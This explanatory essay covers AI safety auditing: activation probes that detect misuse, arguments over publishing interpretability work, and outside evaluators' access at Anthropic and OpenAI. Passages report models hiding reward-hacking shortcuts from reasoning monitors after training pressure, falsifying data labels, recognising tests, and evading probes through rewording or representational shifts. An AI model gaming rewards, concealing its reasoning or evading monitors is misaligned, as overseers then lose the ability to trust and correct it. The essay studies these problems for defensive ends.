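Anthropic's system, described by Cunningham and colleagues, uses a probe to screen every exchange and a second stage to recheck the suspicious ones. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the company's first classifiers, and it cost about a fortieth as much to run as an intermediate version without probes. In 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker found a single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. This result is strong, but it doesn't guarantee that the system can't be broken. A predecessor without probes had passed a similar test, and experts outside the testing programme later broke it with considerable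 effort and automated tools.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues reported a probe that outperformed a full language model. They split records of AI agents at work into short chunks and labelled each one, so that the probe could learn to tell a harmful request from the refusal that followed it. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless records, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, and a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe slowed the monitored model's output by only 0.6%, using one extra graphics processor. In a replay of earlier attacks, it would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but those attackers had not been trying to evade it. The probe may also have had an advantage over Kimi K3, because its training labels came from the same process as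 the test labels.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found much weaker performance when they reworded requests. They tested 38 ways of reading harm from activations on 15 open-weight models, and asked whether each one detected the harmfulness of a request or just the model's plan to refuse it. They describe a probe's score, leaving out noise, as a mixture of the two:

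score = a · judgement + b · plan

Suppose a probe's score is *a* times the model's judgement that a request is harmful, plus *b* times its planned chance of refusing. Clever wording lowers the planned chance of refusal from 0.9 to 0.1 but leaves the judgement at 1. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8, the score falls from 0.92 to 0.28, and the probe misses the harmful request just when the model is likely to comply. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, the score falls only from 0.98 to 0.82.

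Activations at the end of the request mostly reflected a judgement of harm, but the probes that read them performed poorly on reworded requests. In every model, a simple classifier based on the words in the prompt ranked requests by harm more accurately than the original end-of-request probe. Activations just before the reply were more informative. Probes there caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same rate of false alarms. But these probes largely tracked whether the model was about to refuse, and part of their lead came from refusals that the researchers' keyword check had missed.

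The two studies are compatible. Alfano and colleagues trained their probes on over a million labelled chunks and could observe what the model did after the request, while Mishra and colleagues trained simpler probes on far fewer examples and applied them to the request alone. The additional data and access to the model's actions probably explain much of the difference in results. A developer considering such a probe should test it on requests that the model is fully willing to answer, because a probe that only detects planned refusals will miss them.

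## The arguments over publishing interpretability findings

Published research on model activations led to the probes that now check requests for signs of misuse. It also led to the finding that made it easier to remove models' refusals. Researchers have argued since at least 2022 about how much of this work to publish.

The case for publishing is much the same as in any science. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) add that alignment probably needs many people combining different approaches, and that newcomers rarely get to see privately circulated drafts. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences, illustrate the benefits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for several open-weight models, and outside groups used these to show how often the explanations are false and how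 little a high reconstruction score guarantees. Without the release, most of the public evidence about the method would have come from the company that invented it.

Publication could also do harm, in four ways:

- It can show people where safeguards are weak.
- It can help developers build more capable models.
- It can teach later models what auditors look for.
- It can tempt developers to train models against an audit signal until the signal stops working.

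### Exposing weak safeguards

The evidence that publishing interpretability findings causes harm is strongest for findings about safeguards. After "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" appeared in 2024, people released thousands of models modified to refuse less, although nobody knows how many would exist without the paper.

Publishing a defence can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that someone who knows how a detector works can design an attack to avoid it. They cite Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. When the researchers kept only the Grover articles that passed its detector, the detector was less accurate on those articles unless it was trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a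 reason not to make a detector freely available.

A misuse probe on a closed model should be harder to exploit in this way, because an attacker would need the model's activations as well as the probe. A general description of how such probes work probably helps other developers a lot without helping attackers much.

### Making models more capable

Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways interpretability could make models more capable. It could produce a better design directly, inspire one, or speed up development by showing engineers whether a model has learned what they wanted. In 2023, they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable.

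Two papers describe more capable designs that their authors confirmed were inspired by interpretability. Both drew on Anthropic's work on induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. One design, H3, largely replaced attention, which requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length, with a method that scales as n log n for a text of n tokens. Lengthening a text from 10,000 tokens to 100,000 multiplies the computation by 100 for attention and by about 12.5 for the other method. At the time, researchers following the debate knew of no state-of-the-art model that had benefited from interpretability work.

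There may be more examples, depending on what counts as interpretability. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the long study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements, but includes in that study informal analyses that relied partly on intuition. McKernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, count DeepMind's Chinchilla paper as interpretability. The paper worked out how model size should grow with the available computing power, and it led to a better model. However, it compared the performance of whole models without looking inside them, so it has little bearing on whether auditors should publish.

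Hobbhahn and Chan doubted that interpretability would stay harmless. They thought a tool's usefulness for capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment, so interpretability may have been harmless only because it did not yet work well. One researcher they consulted thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that performed about as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Anyone who understood models that well could probably also design far more capable ones.

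This argument is hard to test, because its supporters can explain any absence of harm by saying the tools are still poor. But if it is right, side effects should appear as the tools improve, and the tools have improved. An NLA helped Anthropic trace Claude Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language to faulty training examples, which helped explain the behavior and also suggested a fix that would make the model more useful. Goodfire wants to go much further, using interpretability to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data, which it calls "intentional design". If that works, it will be hard to separate from capabilities research.

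Publishing interpretability findings seems to have done little harm so far, and the worry is about a rare, large advance. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few publications to account for most of the effects, good and bad. The absence of harm from five minor papers would therefore be weak evidence about the risk from a major one.

### Teaching models what auditors look for

Published audits have already complicated later ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the 2025 auditing game, they chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it was unaware of the paper about the game. An auditor familiar with the paper could have named the fictional Oxford study without investigating.

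Such contamination raises the scores and can also shrink the measured difference between tools. Suppose that an auditor succeeds in 20% of audits with one tool and 40% with another, and that in 30% of the audits it would otherwise fail, it reproduces the published answer from memory. The success rates become 44% and 58%, and the gap between the tools shrinks from 20 points to 14.

The choice of Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor is evidence that researchers take contamination seriously, but it addresses contamination of the auditor rather than of the model under audit. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing another auditor or planting a new fault, though suitable auditors become harder to find as newer models are trained on more recent text.

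A model under audit could do more damage with the same knowledge. Hobbhahn and Chan expected future models to read about how researchers measure their safety, and doubted that any filter could keep all of that material from them. Models do recognise published tests; for example, NLA explanations for Opus 4.6 described one GPQA problem as "GPQA-style". Documents about how models are assessed can also change their behaviour, as happened with the chocolate-adding model.

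But in that case, researchers had written the documents for the purpose and then trained the model further. A model that read a real paper on auditing and used it to evade an audit would be much stronger evidence, and neither example is close to that.

Knowledge of published methods should also help a model less against white-box audits than against behavioural ones. A model that recognises the blackmail test can pass it by not blackmailing anyone, but one that has read about linear probes would still have to change its own activations in the right way while doing its task. Recent models are better at controlling their written reasoning, but that doesn't mean they can control their activations.

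This is a reason to publish a method but keep some test scenarios private. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend holding some evaluations "in reserve" in any case. Developers could also filter papers about auditing out of the training data, as researchers have done with texts on biological threats, using little compute. But models increasingly do the auditing, and a model that knew nothing about auditing might do it poorly.

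### Training against the audit signal

Suppose a probe flags deceptive answers and training penalises the model for every flag. The model can avoid the penalty by deceiving less or by representing deception in a way the probe misses. Either change reduces the number of flags, so the developer can't tell from the probe which one happened. Hobbhahn and Chan call this problem "leaking the alignment test set".

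The clearest evidence concerns written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on what a model wrote while reasoning. The frequency of words about reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) fell by 61%. But features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

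The 61% refers to how often certain words appeared, not to how many shortcuts the model admitted. If the 26% increase reflects the true number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone tracking those words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

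The explanation is more convincing because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning. However, this evidence comes from only one pair of small runs.

Training against a detector that reads a model's activations creates the same basic incentive as training against one that reads its written reasoning, because both reward the model for not triggering the detector. The analogy is weaker for how the model can avoid detection. A model can leave a word out of its reasoning and still take the shortcut. But if its later layers need to represent deception for it to deceive, it can't simply delete that representation, though it might move it somewhere the probe doesn't measure.

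Direct tests on activations have been more encouraging. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training three open-weight models against probes for harmfulness or dishonesty, with the probes updated during training. New linear probes trained on the resulting models worked almost as well as on the originals. They scored 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, where the score is the chance that a probe ranks a random example with the property above a random example without it, and guessing gets 0.5.

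*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that the training method affects whether probes can still detect toxicity afterward. When the researchers trained models on pairs of better and worse answers, using a probe to provide the training signal, toxicity remained easy to detect in the activations. Supervised fine-tuning against the probe did not preserve detectability in the same way. When a classifier replaced the probe in the training on pairs, probes became much less accurate. Developers may therefore make a model harder to audit with probes even if they never train against one.

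These experiments make it unlikely that training against a probe always ruins it. But toxicity is easy to see in a model's text, and the new probes for harmfulness and dishonesty were tested on the same kind of data they were trained on. Auditors mostly worry about concealed aims, which nobody can label as clearly.

### The dispute over using internals in training

Some safety researchers call the use of interpretability in training "the most forbidden technique". Nanda (2026) disagrees, at least about research, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda argues that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that whether internals are a worse measure than behaviour is an empirical question. Internals might be better for some purposes, such as rewarding a model for doing the right thing for the right reason.

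Nanda distinguishes between ways of training a model against a probe. Developers can calculate exactly how to change the model's weights to lower the probe's score, or they can use the score only as a reward, which gives the model less information about how to fool the probe. They can also keep the probe fixed or retrain it regularly. Nanda is more worried about retraining, because a model that keeps evading new probes may end up with activations that no simple probe can read. The 2026 experiment with updated probes is some evidence against that, since new linear probes still worked afterwards.

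One commenter replied to Nanda that training against activations may leave auditors with no untouched evidence. If developers train against behaviour, auditors can still check the written reasoning and, if that fails, the activations. The commenter also expected companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody had shown that it hides bad behaviour, when the companies should have to show that it doesn't.

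Nanda answered that a model's internals offer many kinds of evidence, so if linear probes stop working, more complicated probes or activation oracles may still work. This hope is reasonable, but auditors would have to confirm that each tool still works, and activation oracles have a poor record of revealing hidden information. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test of a model, so there may be less to lose than critics assume.

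The dispute was partly about Goodfire, which critics suspected of planning to sell such techniques to the leading AI companies. Nanda, who had spoken to the company, did not think this was its main plan, and thought the leading companies could develop the techniques themselves if they wanted to.

Secrecy can achieve only so much, because the people best placed to train against an audit signal are the developer's own staff, who may have invented it. Withholding a probe from publication doesn't stop them from using it in the next training run. An internal company rule reserving some detectors for auditors would address the problem more directly and still let researchers publish the general method.

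### Positions on what to publish

In 2022, Hobbhahn took a fairly optimistic view, using an idea from biosecurity. Research on better walls mostly helps defenders, while research on the capabilities of viruses mostly helps attackers. Hobbhahn thought many interpretability methods also favor defenders. This advantage was clearest for general methods, while a detailed understanding of one phenomenon might offer almost none.

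A year later, Hobbhahn and Chan concluded there was no general answer. They recommended judging each project by how easily it could advance alignment compared with capabilities. They would share risky work with a few trusted people first, and release safer work through a specialist forum, a preprint server or a conference. They considered fundamental insights the riskiest, probing less risky, and finding one more circuit (a group of connected parts that performs some task) the least risky.

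The refusal finding fits Hobbhahn's earlier warning about specific phenomena better than it fits this ranking. It was a narrow result about one behaviour and did little to make models more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan were mainly weighing effects on capabilities, so the finding could have counted as low-risk under their test.

*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (Soares, 2023) supported interpretability research but argued that not all of it should stay public indefinitely. Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, but would reach them before it had made AI safe. Researchers would then need to work privately, ideally in a cross-organisation network whose members shared results freely and promised not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares conceded that secrecy would slow research, that closing the field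 early would hinder its growth, and that openly published capabilities research was a more urgent problem.

A commenter replied that Soares had underestimated what would be lost by not publishing, because he treated interpretability as only a search for insights. The commenter argued that the field also produces software tools, which improve when thousands of users complain about them and fix small faults. They would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for good tools that everyone used. The history of NLAs supports the claim that outside users improve tools, although it can't show how many months of faster capabilities progress that improvement would justify.

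Others rejected the idea that interpretability has any special link to capabilities. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that because so few people work on interpretability, publishing helps it catch up with the much larger effort to make models more capable. Researchers should withhold a result if they have a specific reason to think it would improve models, but that applies to any machine learning result. Physicists had good reasons to withhold some work on fission, but it would have been pointless to withhold physics in general because it might somehow lead to a bomb.

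The reply was that anyone in a hurry to build powerful AI would want to hire leading interpretability researchers, whose articles are common reading in machine-learning courses. The two commenters, neither of whom had data, ended up discussing odds for a bet on whether engineers would rank any of Chris Olah's interpretability articles among their ten most useful readings. The objection seems right about most individual papers, but it doesn't address the worry about a rare breakthrough or the other three kinds of harm.

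Several researchers thought the choice of project mattered more than the choice of audience. In the opinions that Hobbhahn and Chan collected, Nanda and Stephen Casper both said that research too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing. Nanda added that beginners worry about this far too much. McKernon and Shovelain suggest studying an AI's values before its plans, because knowledge of its plans could be used to improve its planning. They also suggest making models interpretable to people before making them interpretable to other AIs.

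This advice is easier to apply to planned research than to audits. An auditor may find a weak safeguard without looking for one and then have to decide what to do about it. Human and AI readers have also become hard to separate, now that AI agents use NLAs to investigate other models.

### Why software norms may not carry over

The established practice in computer security is to report a weakness privately to the software's maker, allow time for a repair, and then publish. OpenAI borrowed the language of this practice in 2019, when it described the staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". It released the model in stages because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. One of them objected that software researchers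 often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides relied too much on the comparison with software flaws. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually repair it within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy protects less than it seems to.

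Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003, a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks in each building. Many misuses of AI are even harder to fix because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody would want to give up.

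How easily a developer can fix a weakness found in an audit depends partly on how the model was released. A developer can repair a closed model for every user at once, as with a website. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model are more like installed locks, which have to be fixed or replaced one at a time. Even in a closed model, retraining may not remove a weakness as cleanly as a software patch would.

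Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that a publication most helps people of intermediate skill, because people with little skill can't use it and the most skilled would have discovered it anyway. The range of skill levels that benefit depends on the form of the publication. An idea mainly helps skilled people who had not quite reached it, while working code helps people who could not have written it. Researchers can therefore publish an insight without the code, or put extra effort into a defensive tool and release that.

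Their analysis covers only deliberate misuse and defences against it, not the wider benefits of open science, which may justify a publication that does some harm to security. They tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications with a potential for misuse would harm security on balance, but they base this on argument and comparison and did not measure the effects of actual papers.

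### A decision rule and two invented cases

Shevlane and Dafoe's main factors can be reduced to a rough rule. Let D be the harm that defenders could prevent by making full use of a finding, beyond what they could do without its publication. Let r, between 0 and 1, be the ease of repair, or the share of D that they could achieve in practice. Let A be the harm that attackers could do with the finding, and q the chance that they would discover it without the publication. Publishing in full then improves security if

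r·D > (1 − q)·A

Both of the following cases are illustrative, and the numbers are in arbitrary units of harm.

In the first case, auditors discover that a probe guarding a closed chatbot misses harmful requests in one unusual format. They tell the developer, which retrains the probe within a week. Other companies use similar probes and could make the same repair. Suppose D is 10, r is 0.9, A is 4 and q is 0.5. A is low because attackers would have only a short time to exploit the other chatbots. Publication would prevent 9 units of harm and add 2, so the auditors should publish after the developer has made the repair.

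In the second case, auditors discover that a safeguard in a popular open-weight model depends on one small part of the model's internals. The developer can strengthen the next version, but thousands of people already have copies of this one. Suppose D is again 10, but r is only 0.1. A is 8, because the weakness takes little skill to exploit, and q is 0.3. Publication would then prevent 1 unit of harm and add 5.6. The auditors should withhold the procedure, report that the weakness exists and how serious it is, and give the details to the developer and to researchers working on defences.

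The second decision would change if q were above 0.875, because attackers would then almost certainly find the weakness without help. Nobody can estimate q very precisely, and researchers who want to publish have a reason to estimate it high. Shevlane and Dafoe would also exclude one common argument for a high value, that another research group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned this way, all of them would publish, so Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to decide.

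The rule is less useful for the other kinds of harm. A paper that makes models more capable has no obvious attacker, and repairing a contaminated audit means running a new one. But in all these cases, wrongly publishing a finding is harder to undo than wrongly withholding it, which Hobbhahn and Chan give as a reason for caution by default. Researchers can publish a withheld finding later, although defenders go without it until then, but they can't take back one that people have already copied.

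## Who may see and alter a model's internals

Auditors can publish only what they can find, and what they can find in a closed model depends on the access its developer grants. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the company, on quite different terms.

### Levels of access

| Access | What an auditor can find out | What could leak or go wrong |
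|---|---|---|
| Queries | How the model behaves in the situations the auditor thinks of | Wording that gets round safeguards; answers that a competitor could train on |
| Output probabilities | How close the model came to answering differently | More information per answer for anyone copying the model |
| Reading activations | Whether the model represents something it doesn't say, such as being in a test | Clues to the model's design and to what its monitors detect |
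| Steering | Whether a representation affects behaviour | Weaker refusals, deliberate or accidental |
| Fine-tuning | Whether the model is hiding abilities | Removal of safeguards |
| Full weights | Anything that a test on the model itself can show, including tests nobody has invented yet | A permanent copy that the developer can't recall |
| Training data | Where a fault came from | Trade secrets and personal information |

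Someone with the full weights can do everything else in the table except see the training data. That exception matters because one team in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game succeeded by searching the data, without using the weights it had. Some developers hide the raw chain of thought from ordinary users, so an auditor may need permission to see it even for black-box work.

A developer can grant several of these kinds of access without handing over any files. A hosted steering service, for example, lets researchers alter the activations of a model that stays on the provider's machines. The provider can leave out features it considers dangerous, cap the strength of steering, check the answers with a classifier and log what each user does. Leaving out dangerous features is not enough, because steering a model to answer in JSON also weakened its refusals. The classifier would catch some of the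 resulting harmful answers, but it would also block auditors who are studying such answers, so approved auditors would need looser rules. If the hosted model is open-weight, users can avoid all these limits by downloading it and steering it themselves.

### The case for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known argument for giving auditors more than query access. An auditor limited to queries must find failures largely by trial and error. An auditor with white-box access can search for them directly using gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output. The auditor can also interpret the model's activations, or fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation,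 data and the developer's own test results, because these suggest where to look. They wanted auditors to disclose what access they had, since finding no problems after a week of queries is much weaker evidence than finding none after months with the weights.

The obvious objection to giving auditors access to a model's internals was security, so Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards. For instance, an auditor could run tests on the developer's servers without holding the weights, or work in the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement.

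*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) took a more modest position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaving open when auditors need more. Black-box tests work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks. The paper also described their results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice, a claim that is hard to maintain now that models recognise tests.

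Apollo Research, which tests leading models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also remarked on being tested in 41–51% of samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

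The overall cheating rate of 0.17% is much less reassuring if Astra often recognised the test without saying so. Suppose instead that it remarked on every test it recognised, did so in 51% of the labelling runs, and never cheated in those runs. All the cheating would then have come from the other 49%, where the rate would be 0.17% / 0.49, or about 0.35%, which is still very low. Transcripts can't show how often Astra recognised a test without saying so, but activations might.

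In May, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with AVERI, had already argued more generally that developers should give outside evaluators raw chains of thought, activations, the ability to fine-tune the model, and versions of it with fewer safeguards. The post says that if a developer steers its own model to suppress awareness of tests, outsiders should be able to do the same. It also proposes "access parity", under which outside evaluators would get access equivalent to whatever the developer's own evaluations relied on, unless the developer could show that they didn't need it. This is probably the most practical of the proposals, because nobody has to agree in advance on which white-box tools work.

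Apollo overstates the case in places. It wants evaluators to assume that models always recognise tests and that this always affects the results, but suppressing awareness in Claude models has mostly had modest effects. It also describes activations as a signal that training can't suppress as easily as outputs. Early experiments on training against probes fit this claim, but they did not involve models with concealed aims.

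In AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models with planted faults, the most useful tools were black-box, which complicates the case for giving auditors access to a model's internals. Those tools did need control over the raw text that the model continues, including the first words of its answer, and ordinary chatbots don't give users that control. Developers could give it to auditors without revealing anything about a model's internals, so it would be an easy place to start. The stronger reason for opening up the internals is that auditors need to check whether a good test result depends on the model detecting that it is being tested.

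### Why developers set limits

Every outside organisation with access is another target for thieves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes no sensitive information leaked either time. A similar theft from an evaluator that held a closed model's weights would be far more serious.

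Better security doesn't solve the problem of trade secrets, because evaluators are supposed to see some of them. Anthropic lists information about compute and training among the things it can't share publicly. An evaluator who learns how one company trains its models will still know it when working with another company. Apollo Research sees a role here for independent evaluators, who can review sensitive internals and report only their conclusion. Readers then have to take that conclusion largely on trust. Apollo adds that evaluators could build expertise by working with several developers if such reviews become normal.

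The risk of misuse depends on the kind of access. Someone planning an attack would get very little help from reading activations on a developer's own machines, but much more from fine-tuning the model or using one with few safeguards.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep the questions in their held-out tests private. If a developer saw those questions, it could train on them, deliberately or not, and the test would lose its value.

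Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examined how to secure evaluations that outsiders run remotely with more than black-box access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, argues that having evaluators work at the developer's site instead allows deeper and more flexible assessments under stronger security controls. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disputes. Working on site makes the evaluators' privacy harder to protect, since they may run their secret tests on the developer's equipment.

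### What the European code asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Apollo Research, it requires rigorous evaluations of models that pose systemic risks, and methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, for example by sandbagging. An appendix defines "adequate access" for a company's in-house evaluators as including, "as appropriate", chains of thought, activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind the output probabilities).

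That last phrase leaves companies a lot of discretion, and in-house evaluators need the least help getting access. Apollo wants official guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access, which would give outsiders a firmer basis for requesting it. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI rest on public pledges and negotiated terms.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading AI companies to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. Amodei cited the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise.

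Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started working with a team from METR. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. If Anthropic's team uses interpretability tools, METR's evaluators should be able to use them too. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

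METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

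METR was free to say all this, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the conclusions, and METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Such redactions could weaken an alignment audit even more, because information about training is both commercially sensitive and often the best evidence of where a fault came from.

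The lack of a veto seems to have some value. METR was able to disagree with Anthropic publicly. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it can't be. Gyges says that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, which would disqualify a financial auditor. METR disclosed those ties itself, and it had raised commitments of about $71 million by August, so it can presumably hire more staff. Gyges's other objection is harder to answer. Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

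### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for the other two in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

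| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, examining whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs, and alignment | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published along the way |
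| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then probably a test of its monitors | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, subject to OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | One report, covering released models only and subject to redaction |

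Under the general terms, assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. In the principles it published in September, OpenAI had already asked for time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a weakness that attackers could exploit and OpenAI could repair, but less sense for a finding that a model is deceptive, which the public may need to know before there is a fix. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* similarly gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities that have a feasible technical fix, and puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

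The restriction on unreleased models may be the most serious. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so the people overseeing the company should at least hear of a problem.

The assessors won the right to report the restrictions placed on them. Transluce will disclose what extra access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand redactions from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. These rights don't replace missing evidence, but they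 make it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow assessment as a thorough one.

### Goodfire's two roles

Goodfire, the interpretability company behind some of the recent work on neurons, is the only one of the four whose announced task is to analyse model internals. It will do some of this work while models are still training. A developer that finds a fault during training can compare checkpoints to see when it appeared, search for the data that caused it and correct the problem before the model is finished.

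OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are primarily for its own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help with interpretability but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems a fair description. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public can't expect from it the kind of independent verdict that Apollo, METR and Transluce are supposed to provide.

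Debugging training runs with Goodfire's tools could also make those tools less reliable for auditing the finished model, as training against a probe might. OpenAI could keep some detectors out of the debugging and let another assessor apply them to the finished model.

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. According to reporting relayed by Mowshowitz, Goodfire turned down an acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable without one. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who argues that most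 single neurons are readable.

Goodfire also has backing from Anthropic, which is one of OpenAI's main competitors and would benefit from learning its secrets. Goodfire could have a reason to please OpenAI, which might bid again. These possible conflicts of interest don't show that Goodfire will do poor or biased work, and turning down $5 billion is some evidence that it wants to stay independent of OpenAI.

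Ordinary independence rules don't fit this case well. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but here a competitor of the evaluated company has a stake in the evaluator. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Goodfire could use them to publish who owns and pays it. Transluce set a useful example by stating that it accepts computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI for its pilot, but no money.

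### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many safety researchers think these terms fall far short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

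OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and get official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

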